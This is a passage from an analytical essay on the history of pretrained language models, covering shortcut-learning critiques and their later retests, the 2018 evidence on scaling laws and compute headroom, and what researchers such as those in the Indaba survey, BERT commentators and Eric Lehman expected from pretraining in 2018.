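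His main example is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They added a distracting sentence to the passages in SQuAD, the question-answering test, and the leading systems' scores collapsed. None of those systems had been pretrained in the manner of ELMo or BERT. Researchers were still citing the result years later as a weakness of "current" systems, although the scores had changed:

| Model | SQuAD | First distractor set | Second distractor set |
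|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-base (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-base (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The error rate on the distractor sets halved in two years. The gap between the ordinary score and the distractor scores shrank but did not close, so Jia and Liang's point still held in a weaker form.

Bowman also looked at ten random papers on the weaknesses of pretrained models, all from one 2021 conference. None tested a model released after the summer of 2019, and five tested only BERT. He acknowledged that careful analysis takes time, but a reader who compares the successes of the newest models with the failures of models from three years earlier will badly misjudge the state of the field. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96%.

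He also objected to test sets built by searching for a model's mistakes. Any model that ever errs will score zero on a collection of its own errors, and similar models will do badly too, so the absolute score doesn't measure ability. He was writing mainly about questions people write to fool a model, but the point also applies to HellaSwag, which used BERT as a filter. It applies less to HANS, because McCoy and colleagues chose their templates to test a hypothesis about grammar before they knew which pairs BERT would get wrong.

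Bowman also discussed a theoretical argument for a ceiling. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman found this convincing if meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. He pointed out that the argument has no implications for how well such a system does on text-only tasks, yet other papers cited it alongside shortcut results as though it did.

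He proposed that researchers reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone built the test to trick it or a model like it. He thought this also mattered for safety, because people who believe models can do very little will not prepare for highly capable ones. He acknowledged that hype was a problem too, citing a claim of human-level machine translation.

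### The same tests in 2025 and 2026

*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI correctly classifies 9.5% of the misleading lexical-overlap pairs in HANS. The researchers then used software to find likely shortcuts in the training data and fine-tuned BERT to discount them. Accuracy on the same pairs rose to 54%, though it varied widely between runs, and the MNLI score fell by less than a point. Both versions started from the same pretrained network, so fine-tuning accounts for much of the failure that McCoy and colleagues found.

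Newer models do better on HANS but still have the problem. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, got 98.9% of the entailed pairs and 42.3% of the non-entailed pairs right. The second figure is far above BERT's 4% to 16%, but the model still labeled most non-entailed pairs "entailment".

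Another recent experiment resembles one that Heinzerling proposed. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns, or all the verbs, from inference questions and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained.

| Model | MNLI, complete text | Lead kept without nouns | Lead kept without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 64% |
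| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 50% |

It is strange that a model can keep half of its lead without nouns, when it no longer has the people or things the sentences are about. Shortcuts would explain this, but so would memory, because MNLI has been public for years and the models may have trained on its questions. Some of the remaining words are also legitimate evidence, such as a "not" that appears in only one of two otherwise matching sentences. On ANLI, a harder inference set that people wrote to fool earlier models, all three models kept only about a quarter of their lead without nouns, which suggests that the older dataset accounts for part of the effect.

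Datasets still have artifacts, even when people don't write them. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), researchers had language models write inference questions. A BERT trained only on hypotheses from the Stanford corpus got 72% right on that corpus and 88% on GPT-4's questions, so GPT-4 had reproduced the patterns that gave away the answers in the human-written questions, and had done so more consistently.

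A newer dataset about Southeast Asian culture seems to have far fewer artifacts. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), two versions of Google's Gemma model scored about 87 out of 100 with the premise and under 25 without it, which is worse than guessing. This test may be easier for a dataset to pass than the 2018 test, because fastText had trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled hypotheses and could learn the corpus's patterns, whereas the Gemma models seem to have answered without such training.

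Bowman's rule applies to these results as much as to the old ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B both date from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than either. Their scores show that models still relied on shortcuts after BERT, but not how much the strongest current models do.

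## Signs of a trend in the 2018 results

The general-capability reading depends on a trend rather than a single score, which a flawed dataset can inflate. A trend here means a measured relation between a model's scale (its size, training text or computing power) and its ability on tasks nobody trained it for. To measure one, researchers would train the same kind of network at several scales, test each version without giving it labelled examples, and plot the results. None of the 2018 papers on ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT-1 and BERT contains that plot, but by December parts of it had appeared in those papers and in a few others from the same months.

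### GPT-1's scores during pretraining

Radford and colleagues proposed a reason why pretraining helps. Perhaps a network learns to do some tasks because doing them improves its predictions. When a character in a novel asks a question, for example, a network that can work out the answer will predict the next line better. If this is right, GPT-1 should have some skill at such tasks before any fine-tuning, and more of it as pretraining goes on. Radford and colleagues checked this on four tasks, using only the probabilities that the network gives to text:

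| Task | How to get an answer from the network |
|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | Add "very" and compare "positive" with "negative" as the next word |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | Average the log-probabilities of its tokens and say yes if the average is above a threshold |
| Which answer to an exam question about a passage is right? | Choose the answer whose tokens have the highest average log-probability after the passage and question |
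| Which noun does a pronoun refer to? | Replace the pronoun with each noun and see which makes the rest of the sentence likelier |

OpenAI ran the tests repeatedly during pretraining, and the scores rose steadily. It also reported that randomly initialised networks did no better than guessing, so the skill came from the training rather than from how the questions were set up.

The zero-shot curve from Radford and colleagues is the closest thing to a trend in the four papers, but it falls short of one. It plots one network's performance against training time, over 100 passes through the same books. A network that is still learning improves with time, and that improvement does not show how much better a larger network would do. The vertical axis runs from random guessing to the best specialised system on each task, which makes the tasks easy to compare but hides the actual accuracies. The grammar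 test may not be fully zero-shot, because Radford and colleagues do not explain how they chose the threshold, and choosing a good one normally takes some labelled sentences.

The known accuracies are mixed. The 80% on film reviews was roughly level with older trained classifiers and well below GPT-1's fine-tuned score of 91.3%. Sentiment is also the task where loose word association helps a system most, because "delightful" and "positive" tend to appear in similar contexts. Question answering is much closer to what a generally capable system would have to do, and there GPT-1 scored below a baseline that slides a window along the passage to find matching words.

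OpenAI discussed scale more openly in its announcement than in the paper. It wrote that improvements in the language model were "well correlated" with improvements on other tasks. It also pointed out that GPT-1 had needed only one machine with eight graphics processors and about 5 gigabytes of text, which left "significant room for improvement" from more compute and data. The correlation is the more important claim, but the announcement gives no figures for it. If it came from snapshots of one network during training, it has the same weakness as the curve.

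### BERT in six versions

BERT's developers pretrained six versions of the network, which differed in size, in the same way. They fine-tuned each one five times per task and averaged the accuracies. In the table, heads are separate attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer. The perplexity is for predicting hidden words, so it is not comparable with GPT-1's or ELMo's.

| Layers | Numbers per vector | Heads | MNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | Perplexity |
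|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 12 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 88.4 | 5.84 |
| 6 | 768 | 3 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 90.7 | 5.24 |
| 6 | 768 | 12 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 91.3 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 768 | 12 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 92.9 | 3.99 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 16 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 93.3 | 3.54 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 93.7 | 3.23 |

With each row down the table, perplexity falls and all three scores rise. From the smallest version, with roughly 45 million parameters, to the largest, with roughly 340 million, the error rate falls by about 40% on MNLI and MRPC and by 46% on SST-2. The two six-layer versions differ only in their number of heads, and the one with lower perplexity scores higher on all three tasks. This suggests that how well a network predicts matters, as well as its size.

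The improvement on MRPC with larger models was surprising because the task has only about 3,600 training examples, which a network with 340 million parameters might be expected to memorise without learning anything general. BERT's developers wrote that larger models were already known to help with big tasks like translation, and believed they were the first to show that very large models also help with very small tasks. Their size comparison included only one small task, but in the published test scores BERT-large also clearly beat BERT-base on two other small tasks, RTE and CoLA.

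The gains shrank as the models grew, but the table shows no sign that they were about to stop. Going from 3 layers to 12 at the same vector length added 6.5 points on MNLI, and tripling the parameters after that added 2.2.

This is excellent evidence for the transfer reading, but it has one large gap as evidence for the general-capability reading, because BERT's developers trained all six versions on labelled examples of each task before testing them. A bigger network was a better starting point for learning MRPC from 3,600 examples, but they did not test whether it could do MRPC at all without any examples.

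### A deeper ELMo

A study from August 2018 seemed to point the other way. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, compared several kinds of network as sources of ELMo-style vectors, and along the way they trained a four-layer version of ELMo's two-layer LSTM. This doubled the parameters in the layers that read the context, from 76 million to 151 million, and cut the perplexity from 39.7 to 37.5. The task scores hardly moved:

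| Word vectors from | MNLI | Semantic roles | Sentence structure | Names in news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| Two-layer LSTM | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| Four-layer LSTM | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |

The four-layer network was only slightly better at language modelling than the two-layer one, though a sceptic could fairly cite it as a better language model that was no better at anything else. Its logarithm of the perplexity, the penalty that training minimises, was about 1.5% lower. The largest BERT improved on the smallest by about 34%. The four-layer network's gain of half a point on MNLI is, if anything, slightly larger relative to its improvement in language modelling than BERT's gain of 8.7 points. This comparison is crude because the two penalties measure different prediction tasks, and it does not explain the other three columns, where the gain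 was close to zero or negative.

There are also only two data points here, and Peters and colleagues wanted networks of about equal skill so that they could compare designs, not measure the effect of scale. They also kept the language model frozen and put a large task model on top. The 2019 revision of the BERT paper suggested that fine-tuning the whole network lets a task benefit from the extra size in a way that frozen vectors do not. That is plausible, and a reader in 2018 could have guessed it, but no experiment by then had varied size and fine-tuning together.

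### Winograd schemas

In the same month as GPT-1, two researchers at Google Brain tested language models on Winograd schemas. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to from the trophy to the suitcase, so grammar doesn't determine the answer. The test's designers also tried to pick questions that word statistics could not answer.

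Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, put each noun in place of the pronoun and asked a language model which version was more probable. Their better method scores only the words after the substitution. If the pronoun is word $k$ and the candidate is $c$, the score is:

$$\mathrm{score}(c)=P(w_{k+1},\ldots,w_n\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{k-1},c)$$

For the trophy sentence, this method compares the probability of "is too big" after "the trophy" with its probability after "the suitcase". Leaving out the probability of the noun keeps the model from picking "suitcase" just because "trophy" is a rare word. GPT-1's pronoun test works in nearly the same way.

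The main test has 273 questions, and guessing gets about half of them right. The best earlier system, which used labelled data and a knowledge base, scored 52.8%. One of Trinh and Le's language models scored 56.4%, ten combined scored 61.5%, and fourteen scored 63.7%. None of their models was trained on labelled schemas.

With 273 questions, chance typically shifts a score by about three points either way, so 56.4% is a little better than guessing and 63.7% is clearly better. On a second test, the new record was 42 right out of 60, compared with 40 for the earlier best.

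Some of the improvement also came from choosing training data that resembled the test questions. Trinh and Le searched a large crawl of the web for the documents that shared the most words and phrases with the questions, kept the top 0.1%, and trained new models on those. One such model scored 62.6%, more than an ensemble of the ten earlier models. They did not use the answers, and other teams had also looked things up after seeing the questions. Still, the result is weaker evidence of general common sense than the same score would be from a model whose training data was chosen without using the test questions.

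They argued that their system had "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge" because it often identified the word that decides the answer, like "big". Where that word came after the pronoun, it was among the model's two most influential words in 97 of 133 correctly answered questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there may be few words after the pronoun. In the trophy sentence there are only three, so picking two at random would include "big" two times in three.

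Trinh and Le's results are hard to read as a trend because they compared kinds of text rather than amounts. If anything, their comparison is evidence against simply adding more text. Models trained on the passages from SQuAD, a tiny collection, did better than models trained on a billion words of news or ten billion words from the web, although the SQuAD models could start from parameters already trained on the news. Training on varied text helped, and so did training on stories. The paper does show that a plain language model could beat purpose-built systems on a common-sense test with no labelled examples, although all the systems still did badly.

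### Predictable error curves

The best evidence that scale would keep paying off came from outside the pretraining literature. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a study from the Chinese company Baidu, used about 50 years' worth of processor time to train networks on larger and larger portions of several datasets. At each step they searched for the best model size. In translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, the error $\varepsilon$ followed a power law in the number of training examples $m$:

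$$\varepsilon(m)=\alpha\, m^{\beta}$$

The exponent $\beta$ is negative and sets how quickly the error falls. The curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from the exponents.

| Task | Exponent | Drop in error from doubling the data | Data needed for a 10% drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | −0.309 | 19% | 1.4 times as much |
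| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 19% | 1.4 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 8% | 2.3 times |
| Predicting characters | −0.094 | 6% | 3 times |
| Predicting words | −0.066 | 4% | 5 times |

The rows use different measures of error, so they are only roughly comparable, but language modelling is by far the worst. Halving the error in predicting words would take about 39,000 times as much text. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models needed "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy".

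One could read this as discouraging or promising. The curve for words did not level off over a 400-fold range of text. When the largest models drifted above the line, tuning the training settings brought them most of the way back. Two different recurrent designs had almost the same exponent, so the line did not seem to depend on a clever architecture. Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to flatten eventually, since no one can predict text perfectly, but had not reached that point on any real task.

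The paper's experiments did not include Transformers or test transfer learning. Its language-modelling curves measure only the error in predicting the next word, and the paper does not examine whether a model with lower error could also answer questions.

### A five-billion-parameter language model

*Mesh-TensorFlow* (November 2018) introduced software for splitting one network across hundreds of chips. To show that it worked, its developers trained Transformer language models of seven sizes on a billion words of news and on more than five billion tokens of Wikipedia. The largest model was about 40 times the size of GPT-1.

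| Parameters (billions) | Perplexity per word, news | Perplexity per token, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 35.0 | 8.74 |
| 0.22 | 31.7 | 8.03 |
| 0.37 | 28.9 | 7.44 |
| 0.67 | 26.8 | 6.99 |
| 1.28 | 25.1 | 6.55 |
| 2.48 | 24.1 | 6.24 |
| 4.90 | 24.0 | 6.01 |

This was the year's cleanest comparison of model sizes, because the developers widened the same design at each step and changed little else. On news, the last doubling barely improved perplexity, and the developers suspected that the network was overfitting by memorising its billion words of training text. A small adjustment to its outputs brought the perplexity down to 23.5, a record for that dataset. On Wikipedia, with several times as much text, perplexity was still falling at the largest size. That fits the Baidu result that models and data need to grow together.

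The translation experiments showed the same pattern. English-to-French translation kept improving as the models grew to 2.9 billion parameters. English-to-German translation, which had far less training data, peaked at a BLEU score of 27.5 and then fell to 26.7 as the models grew.

Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to quality, though. The previous best single network on the news data had 6.5 billion parameters and a perplexity of 28.0, and the new design reached a lower perplexity with a tenth as many parameters. *Mesh-TensorFlow* also printed random samples of its language models' text but didn't test the models on any tasks. The developers could have fine-tuned the seven models on GLUE or run GPT-1's four zero-shot tests on them, but the paper was about software for supercomputers.

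### How much room there was

Further gains from scale depended on whether anyone could afford larger training runs. In May 2018, a month before GPT-1, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the computing power used to train 15 well-known AI systems. By its estimate, the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. The post first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). OpenAI's current version gives 3.4 months.

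AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself, was at the top of the chart. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts its training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. This roughly matches OpenAI's own numbers, since 300,000 times OpenAI's estimate for AlexNet, 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, is 1,740.

GPT-1 had used 0.96 petaflop/s-days. Dividing one figure by the other gives the headroom, the amount by which language models could grow before they needed more computing power than someone had already used:

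$$\frac{1{,}860}{0.96}\approx 1{,}940,\qquad \log_2 1{,}940\approx 10.9$$

So there was room for about 11 doublings of compute. OpenAI hoped its estimates were right to within a factor of two or three. If the ratio is off by a factor of three, there was still room for 9 to 12.5 doublings. Below its chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI listed results that used less compute, including word2vec at less than 0.00045 petaflop/s-days. Compute had therefore also doubled at least 11 times from word2vec to GPT-1. Another increase of that size would have reached an amount that DeepMind had already used.

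Carey guessed that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million in computing, including trial runs, which is a lot for a university but not for Google. He also calculated that, if the trend continued, the largest runs would become too expensive for private companies in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and for the US government in 5 to 6, or in about 10 if specialised hardware made computing far cheaper. But a language model could grow to use as much computing as the largest existing runs without extending the trend.

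The largest *Mesh-TensorFlow* language model trained for 13 hours at about 6 petaflop/s, or roughly 3.3 petaflop/s-days. By the end of the year, that left room for about nine more doublings of computing power, slightly fewer than before. The model was 40 times the size of GPT-1 but took only about 3.4 times the computing power to train, mainly because it went through its text 10 times, compared with 100 for GPT-1.

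OpenAI's chart includes one much larger language training run, a Google translation system at 79 petaflop/s-days, but most of that number is a guess. The direct calculation gives about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, which OpenAI multiplied by the square root of 1,000 to allow for the larger dataset behind the commercial version.

Computing power is only useful with data to train on. AlphaGo Zero made its own data by playing more games, which a language model cannot do, but the web held a lot of text. Trinh and Le selected about a million documents, the top 0.1% of their crawl, so the full crawl held around a billion. They warned that much of it was unintelligible, so anyone using it would have had to clean it first.

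A reader could even have estimated what the headroom would buy. In the Baidu study the best size for a two-layer word model, $N$, grew as the amount of text $D$ to the power 0.69. If computing power $C$ is proportional to size times text, then for the prediction penalty $L$:

$$L\propto D^{-0.066},\qquad C\propto N D\propto D^{1.69}\quad\Rightarrow\quad L\propto C^{-0.039}$$

Using 1,940 times GPT-1's computing power this way means training on about 88 times the text, or 440 gigabytes, with 22 times the parameters, or 2.6 billion. That is a smaller network than the one in *Mesh-TensorFlow*. The penalty would fall by about a quarter, and GPT-1's perplexity would drop from 18.4 to around 9. This estimate applies a curve for recurrent networks to a Transformer that was trained on the same books 100 times, so the 9 could easily be 7 or 12. The more serious problem is that nobody knew what a model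 with a perplexity of 9 could do.

### Why lower error might not have meant new abilities

The best sceptical reply is based on that gap. Perplexity is an average over every word in a text, and most words can be predicted without reasoning. A network can improve the average a lot by getting better at predicting common phrases, the style of a genre, or which names appear together.

Suppose one word in a thousand depends on a real inference, such as working out who committed the crime. A network that cannot make the inference gives the right word a probability of 0.1, and one that can gives it 0.9. The difference in penalty is 2.2 on that word, or 0.0022 per word over the whole text. GPT-1's average penalty was 2.9, so learning to make the inference would improve it by less than a tenth of one percent, too little to see on any curve from 2018. Perplexity could fall by half without the network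 learning to make such inferences, and the curves would look the same as if it had learned.

The weakness in the reply is that easy improvements run out. Once a network has learned the phrases and the genres, more and more of its remaining errors take knowledge or inference to fix, so further gains have to come from fixing those. This argument was reasonable in 2018, but no measurements supported it. Nobody knew at what perplexity the easy improvements ran out, or whether that point was within 11 doublings.

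Walid Saba argued in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018), a commentary on Trinh and Le, that data-driven approaches could not be serious models of common-sense reasoning. Trinh and Le's score of 63.7% does little to refute that claim, but it hardly supports it either, since systems built around explicit knowledge scored 52.8%. OpenAI acknowledged in *AI and compute* that massive computing power "sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms".

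By December 2018, it was well established that larger language models trained on more text predict better. Two separate groups had produced smooth curves with seven or more points, and the money and hardware existed to extend them a long way. There was also decent evidence that better prediction helps after fine-tuning. BERT's six versions supported this, while the deeper ELMo was weak evidence against it. The evidence for abilities that nobody had trained consisted of one network's progress during its own pretraining, one respectable score on sentiment, and a set of pronoun puzzles on which the best system got 174 out of 273. A careful reader could have called the general-capability reading a live possibility and worth several million dollars to test. Calling it likely would have meant assuming that better prediction leads to general untrained abilities, which the results had not established.

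A first test would have taken far less compute than that. Training GPT-1's design at a quarter and at four times its original size, on the same books, would have taken about 4 petaflop/s-days, not much more than *Mesh-TensorFlow* used in 13 hours to train its largest language model. Running the four zero-shot tests on all three networks would then have produced a three-point version of the missing curve. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-2 in February 2019.

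## What researchers said in 2018

In 2018 no one had measured a trend in pretraining results, so any claim about where pretraining was leading was a forecast. Statements from the time are better evidence of what people expected than their memories are now, because people tend to remember their forecasts as closer to what happened than they were. The largest set of dated statements comes from a survey in late summer 2018, after GPT-1 and before BERT.

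### The Indaba survey

*Frontiers in Natural Language Processing Expert Responses* (2018) contains written answers from 26 researchers. Kamper, Ruder and Gouws collected them for a September 2018 session at the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly meeting for machine-learning researchers in Africa. They asked for the three biggest open problems in NLP, the most influential work of the past decade, anything that had led the field in the wrong direction, and advice for a new graduate student.

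| What the answer contains | Respondents out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Asks for methods for languages or tasks with little data | 13 |
| Asks for language understanding or common sense | 10 |
| Names ELMo, ULMFiT or GPT-1 | 2 |
| Expects general AI from pretraining | 0 |

The count in the second row depends on how strictly one reads the answers. It rises to 13 if it includes Barbara Plank, Karen Livescu and Michael Roth. Plank hoped to get closer to real understanding by studying what models capture, Livescu wanted systems to understand long documents, and Roth wanted them to work out why an author wrote something.

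Half of the respondents wanted ways to cope with little data, the problem pretraining addresses most directly, yet only two mentioned any of the new systems. Asked to name the most influential work, most chose word vectors, the sequence-to-sequence models used in translation, or a 2008 neural network by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston that handled several language tasks at once. That question covered a decade, so a system a few months old would have been an odd choice.

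Bernardt Duvenhage chose the whole family of pretrained language models, from word vectors to GPT-1, and linked to Ruder's ImageNet essay. He also advised students to build something like ELMo for South African languages. When asked what had led the field astray, he named the hype that a chatbot model, given enough conversations, "would by some magic become a conversational AGI". No other respondent used the term AGI (artificial general intelligence). Duvenhage was writing about networks trained on dialogue, not GPT-1, but he probably wouldn't have put it that way if he had expected general AI from GPT-1's successors.

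Isabelle Augenstein, the other respondent who named the new systems, ranked three problems by how open she thought they were. She put ELMo, ULMFiT and Transformers under the third, transfer to domains with little data, and expected many innovative papers on it within a few years. She ranked "true" language understanding first. Readers know, for example, that someone who gets into a car opened the door first, but writers seldom mention this because it is obvious. She concluded that models would need sources of knowledge besides text. Augenstein therefore interpreted the new systems as progress in transfer learning, not as true language understanding.

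Kevin Gimpel wanted systems that build a picture of the world a text describes, including what the people in it want and believe. Until such systems existed, he wrote, all progress was in "pattern matching". He still thought pattern matching could make good products, and he was glad that pretrained word vectors had become standard. Manaal Faruqui was more dismissive and wrote that current neural models just remember patterns.

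Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wrote that "Greed" had led the field in the wrong direction. He said researchers were training models on vast quantities of text in the hope that the models would use language intelligently, but "it cannot happen - whatever the neural architecture trickery we manage to ...", unless they also built models of how the world works. He urged them to pursue the larger goal of solving AI as a whole, which he thought text alone would not achieve.

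Bengio's answer doesn't entirely rule out that text alone could meet his condition. Radford and colleagues had argued that a network may learn to do various tasks because doing them improves its predictions, and it might learn how the world works for the same reason. Bengio evidently didn't expect this, since the first problem on his list was to learn a world model together with the language that refers to it.

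A few researchers leaned towards the bolder readings. Sebastian Riedel thought that learning from small datasets, through transfer and other methods, in many ways covered every other problem, and that common sense would be easy with enough examples of it. On that view, better transfer is a route to common sense, which comes close to the understanding reading. Maletšabisa Molapo suggested that general models might bring significant progress on understanding, but cited Salesforce's decathlon, in which a model learns from ten labelled tasks. Richard Socher, who worked on the decathlon, called multitask learning the next frontier.

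George Dahl wanted "steering wheels" for models that write text, so that a person could have a model edit a passage by giving it a simple instruction. This would be a much more general use of a language model than classifying sentence pairs. He listed it as an open problem and did not suggest that larger language models would solve it. Dahl also thought popular benchmarks made progress look better than it was, and linked to the paper by Gururangan and colleagues on words that give away the answers to inference questions.

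Kyunghyun Cho wrote that the field had made two big leaps, to statistical methods in the 1990s and to deep learning around 2012 to 2015, and that the biggest question was where the next one would come from. He had a guess but didn't share it, and was sure only that a new person or group would start the next leap. He also recalled that an older kind of pretraining, which builds a network one layer at a time, had looked extremely promising between 2006 and 2012 before researchers mostly dropped it. That history was a reason to be careful about the new kind.

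In his post *The 4 Biggest Open Problems in NLP*, written after the meeting, Ruder reported a consensus that no current model showed "real" understanding of language. None of the 26 answers contradicts him, but "consensus" is a little strong, because the organisers hadn't asked whether models understood anything and about half of the respondents did not raise the subject.

The panel at the session discussed a general route to language understanding, in which an agent with a single learning algorithm explores a rich environment and earns rewards there. Ruder wrote that many people thought the field was heading towards such embodied learning, but warned that it would take a tremendous amount of computation. Still, OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, had convinced him that current models could do a lot with far more data and computing power, and he thought the same might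 hold for reading long documents. He considered training a model to predict the next paragraph or chapter of a book, but concluded that it would probably learn too slowly from its examples to be useful.

The survey is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thought. Three organisers picked the 26 respondents for an audience in Africa, which probably explains some of the interest in languages with little data. None of the 26 had worked on ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT-1 or BERT. No question was about scale or general AI, so anyone with bold expectations had to volunteer them.

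Even a perfect survey of this size would leave room for a minority. Suppose that the 26 were a random sample and that everyone with the general-capability view would have mentioned it. If a share $p$ of the field held the view, the chance of getting no mention would be $(1-p)^{26}$. The usual 5% threshold then gives an upper limit:

$$(1-p)^{26}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/26}\approx 0.11$$

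As many as 11% of researchers could have held the view, or 22% if only half of those who held it would have mentioned it.

### Reactions to BERT

BERT came out the following month, and some people started to talk about scale. Thang Luong, a research scientist at Google Brain, tweeted that a new era of NLP had begun and that large pretrained models plus "massive compute is all you need". *Best NLP Model Ever?*, a report on the AI news site Synced, includes the tweet along with praise from Baoxun Wang, chief scientist of the Chinese startup Tricorn. Wang called the paper a milestone and placed it in Google's tradition of "violent aesthetics", by which he seems to have meant a taste for brute force.

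Luong's phrase is a play on the title of the Transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, and is too playful to read as a careful forecast. It is still one of the clearest public endorsements of scale from 2018. He expected scale to bring a new era for language processing and did not mention AI in general.

In November, Cade Metz of The New York Times interviewed a wider range of people. His article, which also ran as Pulse's *Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence*, gives the views of seven:

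| Person | What they saw in the new systems | Limits or worries |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Devlin, who led the work on BERT | BERT grasps many basic relationships between words; old ideas now work because of modern hardware | none given |
| Jeff Dean, head of AI at Google | A first step; more computing power will bring better handling of language | BERT is small compared with Google's plans |
| Jeremy Howard, co-author of ULMFiT | Automation of, or help with, work in law and medicine | Bots that pass for people online |
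| Sebastian Ruder, co-author of ULMFiT | A "wake-up call"; much untapped potential | none given |
| Sam Bowman, New York University | A step towards systems that summarise large, messy collections of information | Such goals are still far away |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | none given | Systems are far from understanding prose, and progress may slow |
| Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI | "Explosive progress" | Machines are far from human common sense |

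Dean came closest to the general-capability reading. He told Metz that BERT was "not all that big in terms of where we want to go", and he was in a position to spend Google's money on something bigger. But in Metz's paraphrase, he expected the benefit to be machines that juggle natural language better. Dean and Luong both expected scaling to keep producing gains, but only in language, which shows that a belief in scale did not require a belief in general AI in 2018.

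Howard said that each new way of doing something at close to human level lets people automate or augment human labour, and he gave lawyers, paralegals and medicine as examples. OpenAI's definition of general AI is also about work, but Howard was describing gains in one ability at a time and did not say that they would together cover most jobs.

Etzioni said that machines were a long way from human common sense, even though BERT had just passed SWAG, a multiple-choice test that his institute had helped create. He said this before *HellaSwag* exposed the test's flaws. Marcus also gave a reason to doubt the pace of progress. He said that researchers tend to work on tasks where they can make headway and avoid the others, which makes progress look broader than it is.

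Bowman called the technology a step toward "a lot of still-faraway goals in AI", such as software that can draw together big, messy bodies of information to help people make important decisions. That task is much harder than the short items in GLUE, which Bowman had helped to build. But it is one kind of ability rather than general AI, and he did not say that scaling up BERT would be enough to reach it.

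Ruder's comment is a rare dated record of surprise. In Metz's account, Ruder and other researchers had assumed that language technology had reached its limit. Ruder had already predicted in July that pretrained models would spread through the field, so pretraining itself can't have surprised him. He was presumably surprised by how much further the scores could rise.

Metz also reported that in the weeks after GPT-1's release, an independent group had turned it into a chatbot, which was leading a competition organised by several top labs. Readers could have noticed that the same network did well at both inference questions and small talk. But the chatbot, like every adaptation of GPT-1, needed further training.

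None of the seven predicted general AI, but this is limited evidence of what they believed. Metz chose whom to interview and which remarks to print, and he paraphrased several of the views in the article. He was also writing for newspaper readers who had never heard of BERT, so he might have left out comments about general AI even if Dean or Devlin had made them.

### Eric Lehman's email

A private email from the end of the year avoids some of these problems. Eric Lehman, who worked on web search at Google, sent it to colleagues on December 26, 2018. It became public because of a court case, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, and the Department of Justice's exhibit list gives the release date as November 8, 2023. The exhibit, Grushetsky, Gray and Lehman's *Re: thought for the holidays* (2023), also includes replies from early January 2019.

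Lehman was nearly certain that within five years a deep learning system would clearly outperform the relevance algorithms Google had built up over 20 years, and he thought it could happen within six months. He used "relevance" to mean whether a document and a search query are about the same thing, and he considered judging this the main task in ranking web pages.

Lehman's confidence came from BERT's recent results at Google. He said it had "abruptly subsumed essentially all preceding work" in web answers, the feature that answers a question directly on the results page. This had completely shocked the team. He expected many ranking engineers to think about BERT in the new year and reach the same conclusion about their own work.

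Google had enormous records of how people use its search engine that its competitors lacked. According to Lehman, BERT had led to a "startling conclusion", that learning from raw text could largely replace huge amounts of this user feedback. A competitor such as Microsoft, Baidu or even a startup might therefore build a better system without Google's records. He recalled that deep learning had similarly eliminated past advantages in translation, and that a small startup had beaten Google's new translator on benchmarks.

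Lehman also gave reasons why deep learning might not take over search for a while. Google relied on memorisation systems that were far larger than any machine-learning model of the time and held a great deal of knowledge about language and the world. He did not want his colleagues to commit entirely to deep learning immediately, because he thought it was probably at least a couple of years from taking over. One colleague replied that six months was a much better estimate than five years. People replying also raised practical worries, such as how engineers would make small, predictable changes to a deep-learning system or anticipate its errors.

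Lehman interpreted pretraining as transfer learning with very large commercial consequences. He believed that predicting text gives a network knowledge that companies had been getting from their users at great cost. He applied this belief to one part of web search and said that machine learning seemed much less suitable for other parts of ranking. The email contains nothing about general AI.

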